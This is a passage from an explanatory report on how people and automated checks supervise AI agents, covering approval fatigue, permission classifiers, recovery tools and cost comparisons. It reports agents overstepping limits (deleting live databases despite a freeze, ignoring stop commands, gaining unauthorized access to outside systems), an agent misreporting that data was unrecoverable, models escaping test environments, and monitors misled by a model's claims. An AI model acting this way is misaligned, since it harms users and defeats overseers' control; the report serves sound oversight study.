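Running the code first is risky, so Patil and colleagues built a prototype that could undo many actions. It can have the AI model write a reversing action along with the original, such as deleting a Slack message after posting it. It can also save the old version of a file, or hold a database change open until the user confirms it. Holding the change open is more reliable, since the model may write a reversal that doesn't work, but it takes more computing power and can keep other users waiting. It also lets the user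 see the actual result before it becomes permanent, which combines prevention with detection.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's permissions. A user might let the agent read her email but not send any, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to her bank account. Povey's tudo could block irreversible actions.

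Patil and colleagues concede that checking results isn't always best. They write that tasting a cake is better than reading the recipe, but that checking the process may be better for an audit report. A report full of invented figures can look just like a good one. Their case for later checking rests on argument and a prototype, not on a test of whether people catch more errors that way.

### Anthropic's study of agent use

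The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from two sources. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users stepped in. The second was the interface through which other firms build Claude into their products, where the researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

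The researchers couldn't link those calls into sessions. Privacy rules also kept them from reading the data, so they had Claude assess how complex each task was, whether a person took part, and whether the action was reversible.

| What Anthropic measured | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
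| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic concludes that new users approve actions one by one and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

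That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

The rise in interruptions may also reflect longer turns. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each instruction led to about five actions for novices and about 12 for experts. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, interruptions would have fallen from about one per 100 actions to one per 130. But expertise in that study means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent.

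Most interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

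Among the sampled tool calls, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but an agent takes many actions in a session. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session of 40 actions, which is about typical for Claude Code, would have a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The true share of sessions is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

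The researchers treat their figures on human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. But they couldn't see checks that customers made later in their own systems. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, so they may find results easier to check than lawyers or accountants do.

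### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention when they click "approve" too often.

The 93% approval rate doesn't establish this by itself. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%. If only one is bad, a careless reviewer who refuses 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would have only a 7% chance of stopping the bad one. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

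Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had risen to 97% by August 2026. The refusal rate had therefore fallen by more than half, either because the agent made fewer bad requests or because people read them less carefully. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command.

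Anthropic also tested whether users catch dangerous commands by planting them. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was announcing an automated check to replace most of these prompts, and the check did much better in the same test. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from fatigue.

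If approvals in the invoice example were this poor, they would miss 86% of harmful payments. The later audit leaves the firm with 58% of the loss on average and costs less to run, so it would be the better choice however large the loss. The usual advice to require a signature when the stakes are high depends on the signer reading the request.

### Vendors change the default

Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

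On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Software now checks an agent's proposed actions, lets the safe ones run and blocks the risky ones. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other apps on several of these plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

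Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has also made automated review the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They report that only about 7% of chats in this mode ever interrupt the user.

These defaults keep preventive controls, but software does the approving and people check the finished work. For example, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning. If the software misses a harmful action at 11 p.m., nobody may notice it for nine or ten hours.

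The new defaults will also make later usage figures harder to interpret. In early 2026, a user who stopped approving actions had chosen to do so, but now many users will never see the old approval prompts.

### How developers describe their own habits

Independent surveys also find that developers combine several kinds of supervision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69% interrupted or redirected agents during a task, 52% checked the result at the end and 40% sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. About half set limits in advance. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share may be higher, since people may not notice or admit the change.

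*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Neither survey used a random sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether developers who check finished code carefully are as careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because code review covers only part of what an agent does. If an agent reads a password file or deletes a customer database while writing a program, the finished program may contain no trace of it.

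Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and were no more likely to restrict access, keep logs or use other safeguards. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

### Firms outside software

Businesses that use agents for other work seem to rely more on people. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial, many in finance and corporate services, and studied 20 cases in depth. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output.

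A person who checks an agent's work only after every tenth step is reviewing small batches rather than approving each action, so a harmful third step will already have taken effect when she reviews it. Claude Code also averages about ten actions per instruction.

Many firms prevent this by not letting agents change anything. In one case Pan and colleagues studied, an agent writes reports on software faults but can't alter the live system. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed limited its agents to looking things up, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. Forrester surveyed 1,279 people who were responsible for or influenced their firms' finances in early 2026 and found that AI carried out only 11% of core finance workflows with minimal human input.

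Other surveys seem to contradict this. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off. But a company may let one agent send meeting reminders by itself and forbid another to touch its accounts, so one survey could accurately count it as permissive and another as cautious. When Zapier, which sells automation software, asked executives about their own policies, 26% said they approved every AI action that was feasible to review, and 15% said their AI tasks ran without any human approval.

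Some firms may even be returning to approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Firms rarely change their policies that fast, so part of the drop may come from different people answering.

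Firms that skip approval need good detective controls, and many don't have them. In the survey Zorz describes, only 49% of organizations could audit every agent action. If this figure and the one for skipping approval cover the same organizations, at least 21% let agents act without approval and can't fully check what the agents did. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports a larger gap. Of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said their agents could make or approve material decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents.

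### Sound supervision or fatigue?

In its February study, Anthropic presents the move away from approval as sensible. It argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends approval for some actions and monitoring or batch review for others, depending on how risky and reversible they are, with more freedom for agents that have proved reliable.

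Developers do pay some attention to risk. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, but only 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Those who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

However, the planted commands are strong evidence of fatigue, and so are people's own accounts. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that when he has three hours to deliver something, he doesn't read any of it. He tests the program and ships it if it works. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because someone who keeps clicking "allow" may just be tired or in a hurry.

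Both explanations are probably right about different things. Approving every action works badly because people stop reading, so giving it up may not reduce safety much. But watching the agent instead has its own problem with attention. A typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and at ten actions a turn, the user has four or five seconds to judge each one. One turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch that long. Once they turn to other work, they can only review the result.

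The person overseeing an AI agent is usually also the user who wants the job done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this double role. Accountants separate duties partly to avoid such conflicts of interest, but a developer who is late with a project decides for herself how carefully to check the agent helping her finish it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how well people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic's usage data record how often people step in, but not how often they should have. A firm could test its own supervision by planting a harmless mistake in an agent's work and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

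## Do the conditions that make later correction work hold for AI agents?

Medicare's hospital audits worked because hospitals expected audits and had the money to repay what they owed. Later correction also requires errors to be fairly rare, and separate enough that one cause doesn't produce hundreds of losses. Somebody has to notice each error before the loss grows and be able to undo it. AI agents change all of these conditions, some for the better.

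### How often agents cause harm

Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI agent took some action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The 24% isn't an error rate, because many of the other records are researchers' demonstrations and nobody files a record when an agent does a task correctly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two public databases but doesn't use them to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

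In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. But these tests tell a model to break into a fictional target, and they run without the usual safeguards, so this rate is not a good estimate for an agent that pays invoices.

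Even a low error rate can produce frequent errors when volume is high. Suppose a clerk gets one refund in 1,000 wrong and handles 80 a day, while an agent gets one in 10,000 wrong and handles 4,800 a day. The clerk makes a mistake about every 12 days and the agent about every two. The agent's lower error rate still favors detection under the break-even formula, as long as each mistake is a separate event.

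### One mistake in many places

A clerk who misreads the refund policy affects only her own customers, and a colleague who reads it correctly may notice. If a firm runs 50 copies of an agent with the same instructions, all 50 may misread the policy in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite an agent from the app-building company Lovable, which wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out. Nobody noticed the error, and it went out in more than 170 apps.

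AI reviewers can share errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if a firm uses one model to write software, defend it and test it, the model will tend to miss the same flaws at every stage.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this effect in yes-or-no forecasts. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about this many independent forecasters:

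n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the forecasters were different models, the correlation fell to about 0.40, and ten of them were worth 2.2 independent ones.

A firm can therefore benefit from buying its reviewer from another vendor, but less than it might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of bad refunds, and the firm adds a second reviewer that also misses 30%. Together they would miss 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they both missed the same refunds.

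Sampling does, however, find shared errors easily. Suppose an agent handles 4,000 refunds an hour and a faulty rule affects 200 of them. Checking every refund at one minute each would take 67 people. But one person who checks 20 random refunds an hour has a 64% chance of seeing a faulty one in the first hour, and an 87% chance within two. She would rarely find an isolated error that occurs once in 10,000 refunds. She also has to recognize the error, which is harder with work such as code that runs normally but does the wrong thing.

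### How quickly the loss grows

Suppose the faulty rule overpays each of those 200 customers by $40. The loss is the number of wrong refunds per hour, times the overpayment, times the exposure window in hours:

| When the firm finds the fault | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| After one hour | 200 | $8,000 |
| After eight hours | 1,600 | $64,000 |
| After three days | 14,400 | $576,000 |

A clerk who made the same mistake ten times an hour, eight hours a day, would cost the firm $9,600 in three days, while the agent loses that much in 72 minutes. If the firm replaces its clerks with an agent and keeps the same weekly review, the review will be a much weaker control.

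The exposure window also affects whether the firm should test new rules in advance. Suppose one new rule in 100 is faulty and a $200 test catches 90% of faulty rules. If customers return none of the money, the test pays for itself when a faulty rule would cost more than about $22,000. The agent would lose that much in about two hours and 45 minutes. A firm that reliably finds faults within an hour can therefore skip the test, but one that reviews refunds at the end of each day should run it.

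Some losses occur too fast for a reviewer to limit them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's allegation that Claude Code destroyed his work. Even a person who is watching may be unable to intervene, and can then only try to repair the damage. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent built with OpenClaw began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

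### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told him about the deletion afterward and wrongly said that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the rollback had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit then began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on one couldn't change the other.

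In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing routine work in a test area when it tried to fix an unrelated problem by deleting something. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours.

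A missing database is hard to overlook, so the main difficulty was restoring it. The database was hosted by a company called Railway. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the route the agent used had no such delay. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway had other copies offsite, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and the founder of PocketOS getting in touch. Most of the disruption therefore came before anyone who could repair the damage was involved. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the agent's route.

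The intrusions during Anthropic's tests were much harder to notice. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Its first report covered three incidents, the earliest in April 2026. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it began searching and about three months after the earliest one. It could reach only two of the three affected organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a fourth intrusion from January, which Anthropic found in August and described in September.

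Only some of this damage was repairable. In one incident, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a site. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. In another, a model downloaded user data and deleted records. The organization may be able to restore the records, but it can't undo the data's exposure.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward missed one incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. An auditor who relies on the bookkeeper's explanation of a payment has the same problem.

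### What people can undo

Some agent errors are easier to repair than human ones, because software can keep old versions of files, as Povey's tudo did. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar tool for commands written by AI. A user who notices a mistake weeks later could reverse that command and keep most of the work done since. She would still have to deal with any later work that relied on the changed files. The tool would block calls to outside services unless the user allows them, because it can't easily undo their effects.

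Existing recovery tools have a poor record. For *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public reports about 38 agent products and found 128 cases in which someone had used a recovery tool in real work. The work recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Undoing an agent's changes led to full recovery in only one of 15 cases. One user ran an undo command on a bad edit and lost some of their own work as well. Another user's undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

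These figures overstate how often recovery fails. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people usually file because something has broken. However, Hapuarachchi found that none of the 38 products had a general way to reverse an agent's effects on outside systems, such as by canceling an order it had placed.

In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, but whether an action can be reversed often depends on what the firm set up beforehand. Deleting a folder does little harm if there is a backup. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire section of a drive, bypassing the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes the loss of "hundreds of days" of production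 work, which forced the broadcaster to postpone the show.

### When an action can be undone, agents act more

Making more actions reversible would reduce these losses, but it can also change what agents do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent's search shows one reservation but reports two matches. The agent can look at the second reservation, ask the user which one to cancel, or cancel the one shown.

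In most of the tests, the agent's tools described the action as permanent. Zhao and colleagues also tested 13 agents with a version that described it as reversible and included a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had held back from the permanent action went ahead more often in this version. Some of the increases were large. When the request began with a clear task and then added an ambiguous one, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often.

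Acting more often isn't necessarily a mistake, because the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose allows an agent to act on an uncertain assumption if it tells the user while there is still time to undo the action. But the agents often failed to tell the user. Of the 12 that acted in the version where the search reported a second match, 11 mentioned that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

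An undo option can therefore increase harm even if it works perfectly. Suppose it raises the number of wrong cancellations from 20 to 50 in every 1,000 requests, and the agent tells the user about half of them. If those users all reverse the mistake, 25 wrong cancellations remain, compared with 20 before. The undo option would reduce the total only if more than five of the other 25 were noticed and reversed by users on their own.

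This was a single test on invented records, and the 13 agents didn't include the newest models. When the action was permanent and the search showed a second match, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked at it and never canceled anything. But when the search gave no sign of a second match, they acted at least 93% of the time. A firm can have the booking system notify the customer of every change, so that the firm doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

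### Can the threat of punishment deter an agent?

Most of the savings from Medicare's hospital audits came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, but audits may not deter AI agents in the same way. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Designing agents to value these things could backfire by giving them reasons to act against their owners or resist being shut down. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most punished agents offended again, typically within an hour of game time. However, 54 of the 57 punishments went to one agent whose instructions told it to create conflict, and the punishments didn't change those instructions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a more optimistic view of material penalties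 and suggests requiring agents to have capital or insurance to cover the damage they cause. This would improve the recovery rate even if it didn't change the agent's behavior. Courts and regulators can still punish the people and companies that run agents, so an audit may deter a careless deployer even if it can't deter the agent.

### What agents make easier

A firm that keeps complete logs can review everything an agent did last year, which it can't do for an employee. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Logs also worked best among the recovery tools Hapuarachchi studied, with seven full recoveries in 25 cases and no complete failures. But many firms still can't audit everything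 their agents do.

Investigators can also replay an agent's work, which they can't do with an employee. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the recorded transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. One model had originally stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, which seemed reassuring, but it continued in most of the reruns.

Partly because of these experiments, Anthropic changed its diagnosis. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A firm that accepted the first diagnosis might have fixed the internet connection and left the models as they were.

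Once a firm knows what went wrong, it can often correct every copy of an agent at once, whereas it would have to retrain its clerks individually. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident, contains it, repairs what it can and writes a rule to prevent a recurrence. The system detected most types of incident in tests, but the researchers had written detection rules for those types beforehand, and an unfamiliar kind of error would be harder to catch.

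Correcting the model itself is less certain to work than adding a rule. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the intrusions, the model responsible took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Correcting an agent also doesn't repair its earlier work, such as the 170 apps with the faulty access check.

### Is there time to learn from mistakes?

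Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades. Organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give firms and regulators time to learn from accidents. They think existing methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access can provide much of the control AI needs. They also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

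Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is already spreading faster than this, partly because people can use it at work before their institutions adopt it. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, which would leave less time to learn from each failure.

The two database deletions fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Both victims got their data back, and both vendors began changing their products within days. The intrusions fit it less well because Anthropic took about seven months to find the January one, and by then it had built several newer models, including one that caused a more serious incident. A firm that replaces its agent's model every few months could likewise discover a serious error only after it has stopped using the model that made it, and would then have to find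 out whether the new model has the same fault.

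## Can cheap automated checks make blocking the better choice for agents?

In the invoice example, blocking was expensive because a manager had to review every payment, at $4 per review, and each false positive cost another $50. When an AI agent does the work, software can check each action before it runs, often in a second or less, and usually only the agent has to wait. If these checks cost less than a later audit, firms have less reason to let an agent's errors through and fix them afterward.

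### How Claude Code checks actions

Anthropic described its automated check for Claude Code in March 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip the check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later with software that keeps the old versions. Anthropic therefore relies on a detective control for these edits. An AI classifier allows or blocks most other actions, including operating system commands and requests to outside services.

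The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but exceeded its authority, and on invented attempts to leak data:

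| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false positive usually leads to one retry.

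### The invoice example with an automated check

Suppose the firm puts a similar check on an agent that pays its invoices. Each check costs a penny and each false positive costs $1. The check has the same error rates as Anthropic's, blocking 0.4% of legitimate payments and missing 17% of harmful ones. The share of payments that are harmful, one in 1,000, and the later audit are the same as before. The costs are illustrative, and a check designed for coding might do better or worse on invoices.

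If a harmful payment costs $1,000, blocking costs 1 cent for the check, less than half a cent for false positives and 17 cents for misses. That is about $0.18 per payment, compared with $1.02 for auditing. The table shows the cost per payment for larger losses too:

| Control | $1,000 loss | $10,000 loss | $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves each payment | $5.10 | $6.00 | $15.00 |
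| Audit afterward | $1.02 | $6.24 | $58.44 |
| Automated check | $0.18 | $1.71 | $17.01 |
| Automated check and audit | $0.44 | $1.32 | $10.20 |

Blocking with the automated check is now cheaper than auditing, however large the loss, because the check costs less to run and leaves the firm with less of the loss. The check pays for itself once a harmful payment costs about $17, compared with about $1,050 for the audit.

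Adding the audit after the automated check becomes worthwhile for losses above about $4,500. If both options include an audit, the manager's approval becomes cheaper than the automated check only when losses reach about $120,000, and only if the manager misses no more than 10% of harmful payments.

These results don't depend much on the assumed costs. If every false positive still cost $50, the automated check would cost 38 cents per payment at a $1,000 loss. The assumed penny per check may also be too high. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 AI models built for quick classification. One of the most accurate took about 120 milliseconds per check and cost $0.46 per thousand, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

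Only about one block in six would be right, compared with one in 23 for the manager, but an agent can retry after a mistaken block. The number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm a check prevents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 40 harmless actions would have a 15% chance of at least one block, so Gusto's blocks could all have been mistakes.

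A lower false positive rate is also not always worth the extra misses. Adding Anthropic's second stage let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. At $1 per false positive, using only the first stage would be cheaper once a harmful action costs more than about $780. However, with only the first stage, the agent would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 240 harmless actions, and a person would have to step in. If that raised the cost of a false positive to $50, the second stage would be worth having unless a harmful action cost more than about $39,000.

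### Results from other developers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do only limited damage. A second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the results with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

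The reviewer also caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a set of artificial tests. That is higher than the 83% for Anthropic's classifier, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which check is better.

Amazon introduced a similar feature for its coding tool Kiro in November 2026. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that fixed rules handled about 70% of actions during a week of internal use, and an AI model reviewed the rest. The model dealt with about 97% of those without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Giri and Raina give no figure for harmful actions missed, so their results show that the check rarely interrupts people, but not how reliably it stops harmful actions.

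In the test with planted commands, the automated classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands, according to Anthropic, while the human testers refused 13.6%. Also requiring human approval would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode and may have chosen differently for different work. It also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

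### Checks that don't use AI

Some errors are simple enough for ordinary software to catch. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested an automated check on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The check verifies that a command follows the rules of the command language, that the program it names exists, and that the program accepts the options given. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones, typically in about 2.6 milliseconds.

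The first two tests caught half of the errors with no false positives. They are exact because the computer itself checks whether it can read the command and find the program. The figure of half depends on Althoubi's test set, which had equal numbers of four kinds of error, two of which these tests always catch. All the false positives came from the third test, which relies on a list of options taken from each program's help pages and sometimes misses one. A firm could therefore block commands that fail the first two tests and only warn about those that fail the third.

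Blocking an invalid command often saves little, because the computer would have rejected it anyway and the agent could have read the error message. Errors that produce no message are more dangerous. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but somebody adds a line near the top before the agent makes the edit. The agent then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, when lines shifted by one, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files.

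Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never changed the wrong text if the software required an exact, unique match. When the software couldn't find the quoted text, the edit failed and the agent could try again. An agent that pays "the supplier in row 40" of a spreadsheet can pay the wrong supplier, just as an agent that edits by line number can change the wrong line. If the agent had to give the supplier's name and account number, software could quickly confirm that it has the right one.

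Stricter matching can leave more edits undone. One tool that Althoubi built made only one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed just 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more lenient method. It refused the rest, and the agent would have to deal with those refusals.

These checks test whether an action can work as written, not whether it should be taken, so a correctly typed command to delete the customer database would pass. Althoubi also created the errors artificially, and the 42 commands and nine edits he tried from a Claude model were all valid, so his results don't show how often agents make these mistakes.

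Software that looks for harmful commands has a harder task. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that applies fixed rules and sends only unclear cases to an AI model. The check took 2.3 milliseconds on average and wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands. Its published scores imply it caught about three-quarters of harmful commands.

### What did the user agree to?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might try to overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorize it.

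*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using 128 tasks, many with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The automated checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user meant to allow.

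A check this poor could be worse than none. Suppose the firm's check missed 93% of harmful payments and blocked 10% of legitimate ones, as Codex's did in these tests. If each harmful payment lost the firm $1,000, the check would cost about 11 cents per payment and prevent only 7 cents of expected loss.

More powerful AI models didn't consistently improve the checks. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had found showed that the action was forbidden. Even a very careful person might have approved these actions without first asking the user.

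Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which projects, owners and systems the agent could touch. When they reran the checks on the same actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the false positive rates fell from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%. The agents also behaved better, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with these instructions.

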